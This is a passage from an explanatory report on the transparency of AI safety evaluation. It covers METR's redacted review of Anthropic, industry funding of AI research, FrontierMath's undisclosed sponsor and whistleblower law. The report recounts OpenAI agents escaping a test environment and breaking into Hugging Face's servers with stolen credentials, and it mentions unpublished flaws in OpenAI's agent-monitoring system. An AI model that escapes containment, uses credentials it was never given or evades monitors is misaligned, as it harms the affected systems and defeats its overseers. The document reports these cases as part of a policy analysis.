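The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic received the full text on October 22, two weeks before publication, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

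METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away the secret. Sorted by the question they bear on, the published and missing material look roughly like this:

| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic removed |
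|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The growth in AECI scores, with several alternative estimates | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing it? | A rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| Will it continue? | The conclusion that no clear bottleneck stands in the way | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

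The last row is probably the most serious loss. Readers can at least dispute the AECI figures, but the claim that nothing will soon slow the acceleration rests almost entirely on trust in METR. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

If METR had not had the right to announce the redactions, readers would have taken the benchmark analysis for its main evidence, when it was only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Anyone who reads METR's table knows what to ask for, unlike the European pesticide regulators, who could not ask for brain studies they had never heard of.

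But the table does not show whether the redacted evidence suggests more risk or less. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. The evidence may be both alarming and hard to interpret, but outsiders cannot check.

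This uncertainty is the best argument for publishing evidence along with conclusions. A competent and honest evaluator's conclusion would be nearly as useful as the data if the data had only one reasonable interpretation, but when several are plausible, other researchers may think of one that the evaluator missed. Narayanan and Kapoor could find such an interpretation for the study of GPT-4 and prime numbers because they could see its test questions.

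METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This leaves no finding for a court or parliament to demand later, as they could if it had only been redacted. The check mattered because Anthropic was calling on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and its own division of computing power would have been good evidence of its priorities.

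### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a fuller private version, which it read during its stay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

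In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR examined the private figures and found that one leading indicator gave a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

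The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance. Work that once took two years would take 365 days at the higher rate and about 371 at the lower. But readers of the public version couldn't see how uncertain the estimate was. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's beliefs about the true figure followed a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the figure exceeded 2 would then be about 46%. If the company lowered the centre to 1.8 because it suspected that the estimate was too high, the chance would still be about 25%. Someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would be unlikely to guess that the company gave serious weight to the possibility that the figure had already reached 2.

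The public sentence may still have been true, since Anthropic's best guess was below two in both versions, and METR's later figures for AI's contribution alone are also slightly below two. Anthropic also told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, and it showed the fuller version to an evaluator that was free to criticise the gap, so its conduct does not resemble the tobacco companies' denials. It is closer to the July 1973 meeting on vinyl chloride, where the industry gave officials an accurate number without the context they needed to judge how seriously to take it. A regulator monitoring a threshold needs to know how confident a company is that it has not crossed it.

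Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. After reading the November report and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra considered evidence up to October, while METR's review covered the models of mid-July, so the two judgments are compatible. But it is awkward that a company both sets the threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, when outsiders cannot see most of the measurements.

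### Rivals, attackers and editorial independence

According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is partly commercial, since a competitor that learned where Anthropic's research was and wasn't getting stuck would know where to spend its own money. It is also about safety, because if fast progress is dangerous, publishing information that speeds it up would increase the danger.

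The safety argument may be right even though it is convenient for Anthropic. It is strongest for details of methods and algorithmic progress. It seems weaker for forecasts of a future model's scores, although rivals could still learn from a forecast whether Anthropic's approach was working. Anthropic alone decided what to remove, so outsiders cannot judge how much of that material deserved protection. A chemical company that wants to keep a substance's name secret must usually give the EPA its reasons, and the agency can reject them.

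A developer may also worry that a report would help attackers. Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier assessment, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Precise details of these vulnerabilities could help someone misuse the agents without being noticed, so there is a strong case for keeping them secret until OpenAI fixes the system. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected the version in use, but METR has not verified this. After a patch, there is less reason for secrecy, and outsiders have more reason to want the details so that someone can test whether the patch works. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions mentioned only other developers, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use a graph of benchmark scores.

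In September 2026, while METR was at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that external evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks and said the discussions had changed quickly, so the companies' early demands may not match the final terms.

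On a narrow reading, Anthropic kept its promise to METR. METR's conclusions appeared, including the unwelcome one about the early-warning threshold, and METR does not report that Anthropic edited them. But "key findings" could also mean the facts that led METR to those conclusions, and Anthropic removed most of those. A Reuters source with knowledge of past dealings with the companies said that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A promise of editorial independence means little until both sides agree on how to handle information that falls into both categories.

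Reuters reported that the companies worried embedded evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. One precaution under discussion was to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but it could also make interviews less useful, because an AI researcher with doubts about a model may speak less freely in front of a colleague who reports to management. Brown & Williamson placed a similar restriction on Jeffrey Wigand, who could discuss its affairs only with a company lawyer present or with a lawyer's approval.

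Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is easier to defend, since accountants and lawyers accept similar limits. But it would hurt the field, because there are so few qualified evaluators and a team can learn a great deal by asking two companies the same questions. The companies also choose their reviewers, so an evaluator that refuses such conditions may lose the work to one that accepts them.

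### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The committee was already investigating the adoption, safety and governance of AI, and had questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in October. Faisal reports that Byrne asked for the unredacted report, or some other access to the missing material, and for the basis for each redaction. Byrne gave the company until December 4.

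Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not discuss them individually. White conceded in the letter, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

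White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. The company had no obvious wish to play down the acceleration, which Amodei had cited as a reason to slow the industry. Investors in Anthropic, which had listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, might even welcome the acceleration. A company can be sincere about a danger and still withhold the evidence needed to measure it. White's letter also mentioned Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anyone drafting such a law would have to decide how to measure the speed, but Anthropic will not show legislators the best measurements known to exist.

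Byrne sent a reply, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), the same day. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

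Byrne has the stronger argument. White objected that the information could help other developers, but a committee reading it in private is not another developer. Some risk remains, because politicians and their staff can leak, and once one parliament has a copy, others will ask for one. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report under supervision without taking a copy. It has already trusted METR's staff with the same information, including one who had been deciding whether to join Anthropic.

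The committee had so far only made a request. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also praised the company for allowing the investigation and said that heavy redactions were acceptable if the report could not have appeared without them. A subpoena would bypass the redaction right in this case. It might also make developers warier of inviting evaluators in, since Anthropic was not legally required to show METR any of this evidence. The tobacco companies faced a similar choice once courts could demand whatever their laboratories produced, and at least one scientist at R.J. Reynolds suspected that this was why his laboratory closed.

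## AI companies' funding of research about AI

Like METR, many academics who study AI depend on its developers for money, computing power or access. Even if a developer never redacts a report, it can influence the evidence by supporting some studies and not others.

### What companies give researchers

AI companies award grants to professors and fellowships to doctoral students. Because the company picks the winners, applicants have a reason to propose questions it will like, even if nobody tells them to. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) points out that this can happen without any intent to manipulate, if the company and the applicants have different ideas of what ethical AI means. A fellowship may have a longer-lasting effect than a grant, since students are still choosing what to work on in their careers.

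Some professors also work at technology companies, which may want to approve what they publish there. According to leaked documents that Abdalla and Abdalla cite, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and made them consult its policy and public relations teams about research on certain topics. An academic who wrote a paper with those scientists would presumably face the same review.

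Computing credits let a university laboratory run experiments it could not otherwise afford. They also make it cheaper to study the donor's models than a rival's, and a laboratory that needs more credits next year may hesitate to embarrass the donor. Early access to a model has a similar effect, because a researcher who loses it can no longer be among the first to publish on new models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns about projects in which a company's scientists get a "first look" at the results. Those scientists could alter a study that was going badly, or abandon it without readers ever learning that it existed.

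Evaluators paid by developers want to be hired again, as Industrial Bio-Test did. That incentive doesn't make their tests wrong, and refusing all help from companies would have drawbacks too. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) saw both problems and opportunities in industry's involvement, partly because companies have large amounts of data on how people use AI.

### How common the money is

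Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015.

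| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Working on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column shows how much the unknown cases matter. If none of the 16 ethics professors whose funding is unknown had company money, the true share was 39%, and if all of them did, it was 71%. Ethics professors were no more likely to have company funding than AI professors in general, so these figures are not evidence that companies were singling out their critics.

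When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted jobs and graduate funding at any point in a career, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known histories had some tie to big technology companies. This measure treats an old internship the same as a large current grant. Later writers have sometimes left out the study's qualifications. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that the "large majority" of academic computer scientists have had money or a job from big technology companies. In Abdalla and Abdalla's data, the share was 84% of professors with known histories but only 47% of all professors, and everyone in the study worked at one of four elite universities.

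Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. They say they cannot prove that technology companies meant to influence academia, since the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through litigation. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the negative gut reaction it provokes, because colleagues had been too quick to dismiss the problem.

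The study describes a much smaller field than today's. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found that AI safety made up 0.5% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. Given the size of those conferences, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290. Nobody appears to have repeated the earlier count of funding ties for people who now write about AI safety and ethics, but several newer studies measure something close to it.

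Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers at ten top AI conferences. About 10% of those from 2018 to 2022 listed company funding. This is far below the 58% figure, which counts any money a professor ever received, because it counts only funding for a particular paper and covers all AI research, most of which has nothing to do with risk. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six universities. The companies produced 383 of them, about a third.

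Both methods miss undisclosed ties, which may be numerous. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) compared 295 articles in leading journals with public records of their authors' funding, employment and collaboration. 49% of the articles had ties recent enough for the journals' disclosure rules to cover, but readers could have spotted ties in only 20%. The 49% is probably too low, because when the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. These figures concern social media research, but Google and Microsoft, two of the four companies in the study, also fund AI research.

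### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch kept the problems unpublished because a model trained on the answers will get a misleadingly high score. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had solved 25.2% of the problems when the previous best was 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

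In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who had written the benchmark's problems didn't know about the funding. According to The Decoder, the post claimed that more than 60 contributors still didn't know after the o3 announcement. The contributors had signed nondisclosure agreements, but those covered only the problems.

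Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive only the questions for those. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. Epoch asked for that permission before launching the benchmark in November and got it shortly before the o3 announcement.

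Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, according to Fortune (2025). That explains why the public didn't know, but not fully why the contributors didn't, since Epoch has acknowledged that the contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor. Some of them might have declined to help a developer improve its models, and they lost that choice whether or not the o3 score was obtained honestly.

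Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check it. The 50 problems with secret solutions are a better safeguard, though a rough one. If a model can really solve 25% of such problems, its score on a set of 50 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 6 \text{ percentage points},$$

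so it would usually score somewhere between 13% and 37%. A model that had memorised most of the other answers would stand out, but one with a small unfair advantage would not.

FrontierMath measures ability, and OpenAI benefited from a high score. If a developer had the same rights over a test of whether models can help build weapons, it might prefer a low score. In both cases, readers need to know who owns the test before they see the result.

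### OpenAI's economists

A company can also filter research by its own staff. OpenAI employs economists who study how AI affects work. Their team was part of a group led by Miles Brundage, who later led the *Frontier AI Auditing* paper. In October 2024, Brundage left and OpenAI disbanded the group. Fortune (2024) reported that the economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage was one of several people at the company who had problems over research they wanted to publish.

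In late 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing unfavourable economic findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who went to work for METR. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

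OpenAI replied that its economists' analysis was rigorous and that it had widened the scope of their work under Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was the one putting AI into the world. That goal is sensible but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can work on a problem and still publish how big it is.

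The accusation is harder to assess than Victor DeNoble's against Philip Morris, which concerned a specific withdrawn paper. No specific study suppressed by OpenAI is publicly known, so outsiders know that some staff objected but can't judge what the public missed. Other economists can look for AI's effects in employment statistics, but they lack OpenAI's detailed records of how customers use its models.

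### Does the money change conclusions?

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) notes that a researcher can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. Still, technology companies seem to think funding matters when it comes from a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of the company, because Oracle helped fund it.

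Barnes and Bero compared reviews of the same evidence on passive smoking by authors with and without industry ties. No one seems to have done the same for AI risk. Researchers could collect reviews on a question such as whether chatbots help novices make biological weapons, classify the conclusions and look up the authors' funding. The results would be harder to interpret than for smoking because the models keep improving, so two honest reviews written two years apart could easily disagree.

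There is more evidence that industry ties are associated with different research topics. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' safety papers increasingly concentrate on alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) and testing before release, while research on ethics and bias now comes only from universities. But both groups neglected high-stakes subjects such as medical use, persuasion and misinformation, which only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers covered. If corporate interests were the main reason for this gap, academics should have filled more of it, though they may be unable to because the companies hold the data on how people use their products.

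Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media research. Industry ties were unusually common in studies of why people share misinformation and unusually rare in studies of how the platforms work. The researchers say they cannot definitively show that funding changed what anyone studied. Another possible explanation is that companies find it easier to share data on users than on their own algorithms.

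Developers also fund and publish research that makes their own products look dangerous. Anthropic published its own analysis of Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, and OpenAI let outside evaluators probe its monitoring of AI agents. Philip Morris, by contrast, did not publish DeNoble's rat experiments in 1984. The AI examples are good evidence against the simplest version of the tobacco analogy, in which industry funding always produces reassuring research.

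AI companies' funding of research into AI's dangers is limited evidence that they are candid in general. A cigarette that causes more cancer has no extra appeal to smokers, but a model that can break into computer networks is also more capable, which may impress investors. Funding could therefore draw researchers towards dramatic dangers and away from those less likely to impress investors, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. Silva's figures are consistent with this. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But researchers who worry about catastrophes would study them without company money, so the figures can't show that funding is the cause.

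### The Health Effects Institute

From 1977, the US Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of exhaust. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other. In 2022 Dan Greenbaum, then president of the Health Effects Institute, called the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. The companies and the EPA had set up the institute in 1980 to produce research that both could accept.

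The institute gets half of its core funding from the EPA and half from 28 companies that make or sell vehicles or engines. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of its board. The board then appoints two committees without asking the sponsors. A research committee chooses studies through open competition, and a separate review committee examines the results.

Sponsors can say which subjects matter to them when the institute writes its five-year plan, but Greenbaum says they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. Researchers may publish in journals, but they must also give the institute a full report of every analysis they performed. The institute publishes all results, positive or negative, with the review committee's commentary. It takes no policy positions because its board fears people would read later findings as a defence of earlier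 opinions.

Unlike the tobacco companies' research council, the institute gets some of its money from outside industry. A carmaker that disliked a proposed study would have to persuade a committee it didn't appoint. The requirement to report every analysis also helps prevent selective publication.

The Harvard Six Cities study was a hard test of the institute's rules. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted of the six cities, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. The study became a major basis for the US limit on fine particles in the air. The EPA, industry and campaign groups called for an independent check, and the institute gave a new team access to the data.

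In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first compared a sample of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the data file the Harvard team had used. Dates of death disagreed in only 2 of 250 cases, but records of workplace dust exposure disagreed in 14 of 249. They also found a programming error that had cut short the follow-up in five of the cities. Correcting it added 14 deaths and 928 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), about 1% of the total. They still reproduced nearly all of the original numbers, including the 26%. They then tested whether the findings held up under other statistical models.

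So an institute that got half its funding from carmakers had checked an inconvenient study and confirmed its main numbers. The public could not see the records and had to trust the team that checked them, as it had to trust METR at Anthropic. But neither industry nor the Harvard researchers could remove parts of the report they disliked.

The balance between public and industry funding can shift. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for the institute's air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Industry's share of the two combined rose from 55% to 70%. Timing may explain some of this, because the five-year grant described in EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* ended in March 2025 and the agency has made a new award for the next plan.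 The EPA also paid the institute $5.1 million that year for separate research on energy.

The process can also be slow. When GAO's *Air Quality Standards* reviewed the institute in 1986, the institute had completed four of its 49 projects. An AI model might no longer be in use by the time the remaining results arrived, whereas diesel exhaust would still be there. The institute's researchers could also sample the air without a carmaker's permission, but a similar body for AI would need a guaranteed right to test the models as well as a guaranteed budget.

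## Agreements that bind AI company staff and the laws meant to protect them

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI made departing employees sign restrictive exit papers or lose company shares they had already earned. The papers contained a broad nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the terms would have barred people who signed from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even using only publicly known facts.

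Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, quit that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. Gantt, in an article for the labour-law site OnLabor, values the shares he risked at about $1.7 million. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put them at nearly $2 million. The shares made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI: Exodus*, so if they were worth $1.7 million, the rest of the family's net worth was about $300,000.

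After news reports about the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts. Kokotajlo could criticise the company, but he was still under an NDA and could not freely reveal what he had seen there.

### Shares that are hard to sell

AI developers pay many of their staff largely in equity, which "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. Someone who quits a publicly traded company can usually sell vested shares straight away, but employees of a private company often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase their shares. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the company controls these offers. It could therefore punish a critic by excluding them from the next one, without taking back any shares.

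This gives a private AI developer a longer hold over people than most employers. After firing someone, it has no salary left to withhold, but it may control access to most of that person's savings for years. Brown & Williamson had a similar hold over Jeffrey Wigand when it stopped his severance pay and health insurance. A stock market listing weakens this hold. Anthropic's staff should find it easier to sell vested shares now that the company has listed, although newly listed companies often make employees wait some months.

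### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind among the signatories. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help. Those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

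The letter reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism over risks. It also asked for an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for employees to be able to go public without punishment if those channels failed.

Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details of what was wrong. That limits the letter's value as evidence, but people under NDAs could hardly have supplied them. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its safety committee. A hotline is useful if managers don't know about a problem, but the signatories were also worried about problems that managers knew about and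 had decided to accept.

### Two disputed sets of dismissals

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the weeks before, she had objected to a product launch she considered risky and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing makes retaliation plausible, but an employee who objects to a launch can also have committed misconduct, and outsiders have no evidence that would settle why she was fired.

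Around October 1, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

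OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information by going outside its procedures. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not describe the violations. In a public statement reported by Chan (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

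The three published a joint letter on October 8 and gave their own accounts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not. All three deny leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

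The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Korbak regards his conversations with METR as his job, and OpenAI could regard the same conversations as mishandling information. The main question is whether he and Balesni had permission to share what they did, and the answer depends on messages and instructions that OpenAI has not published. Wang's case depends on whether she opened the email by accident. She says that she did and that she reported it within minutes (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, and the article takes the employees' side.

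Staff who don't know which exchange with METR broke which rule will probably tell evaluators less, though OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, including the employees' privacy and the chance of a lawsuit. The letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors less access. According to Koch, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days before the firings that committed companies to partner with an independent evaluator.

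An earlier case shows how legitimate and illegitimate reasons for a dismissal can mix. When OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him, because of a memo he had written about security. *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, which sympathises with him, found no denial of this claim. If he is right, sharing the document alone might not have got him fired. Laws on retaliation therefore have to specify how large a part a protected warning must play in a dismissal for it to count as retaliation.

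### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Some of Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain also ban staff for life from criticizing the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over Google's growing involvement in military AI and told the BBC she had decided to ignore the clause. Her colleagues then checked their own contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post report of November 3, says dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some feared it could stop them from warning the public about AI risks.

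Google removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the ban to people who have left, and Google said it had internal channels for safety concerns.

The employees want Google to remove the clause from those contracts too. One told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Inertia could also explain why Google kept the clause, since companies copy old contracts without thinking about every line, though this became a weaker explanation once staff complained and Google changed only the new contracts. If Google will never use the clause,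 it would lose very little by signing a release. A release would protect the employees better than an executive's assurance, because a later executive could change the policy.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already gives AI company staff some protection. Under the Act, a contract cannot prevent a worker from making certain disclosures in the public interest, including about dangers to health and safety. However, the Act sets conditions on who can receive these disclosures, and it doesn't protect all public criticism. It may not protect an engineer who objects to lawful military contracts on moral grounds.

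### What the American and European laws cover

California's SB 53 includes the first American whistleblower protections written for frontier AI. The EU relies on its general Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with senators from both parties. He had written to OpenAI's chief executive about the company's NDAs the year before, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

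| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Staff of frontier developers whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which danger counts? | A breach of SB 53, or a danger from a "catastrophic risk" | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a "substantial and specific danger", or weak security around an advanced model |
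| Who may be told? | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | The company or the authorities, and sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers |
| Can an NDA block a report? | No | No | No, and it cannot force the dispute into arbitration |
| What can a court order? | An end to the retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and temporary relief, under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

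SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A risk counts only if the model is likely enough to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with biological weapons or escaping the developer's control. SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who warned about Gantt's example of chatbots that create emotional dependence and contribute to psychotic episodes. The federal bill, however, would cover warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health.

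The limits on who qualifies matter less when a company has broken the law. California's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee who reports a violation to the government or inside the company, including an ordinary programmer who reports a breach of SB 53. It does not cover warnings about dangers that are legal. Sayidali and colleagues say that New York is the only state whose general law covers such warnings, but the Institute for Law & AI describes an Illinois law that covers them too.

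The federal bill has a gap in its protection of third-party evaluators. It would not protect a METR employee against a developer that METR had assessed without payment, because that person works for METR. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose covering anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. These evaluators are useful witnesses because they may see that a company has published only its favourable results. The EU's directive is broad enough to cover many of them.

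To prove retaliation under the federal bill, an employee would only have to show that their warning was a contributing factor in their dismissal, even if the company also had other reasons. The company could still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. OpenAI would have struggled to show that in Aschenbrenner's case, if his account is accurate. The bill would also let an employee take the case to a jury if the Labor Department hadn't decided it within 180 days.

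Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing, following procedures borrowed from an aviation law that gives 90 days. That is three times the 30 days chemical workers have under TSCA, but much shorter than the deadline for suing. As Gitau and colleagues read the bill, an employee can sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of discovering the key facts, whichever is later, up to a limit of ten years.

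In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical whistleblower protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass. On November 2, industry groups were still asking Congress to use the defence bill for an unrelated cybersecurity measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Neither version of the protections had become law by early December. BillTrack50 lists the stand-alone bill's last action as its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. If Congress doesn't pass that bill before the current session ends in January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

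### One dangerous release under each law

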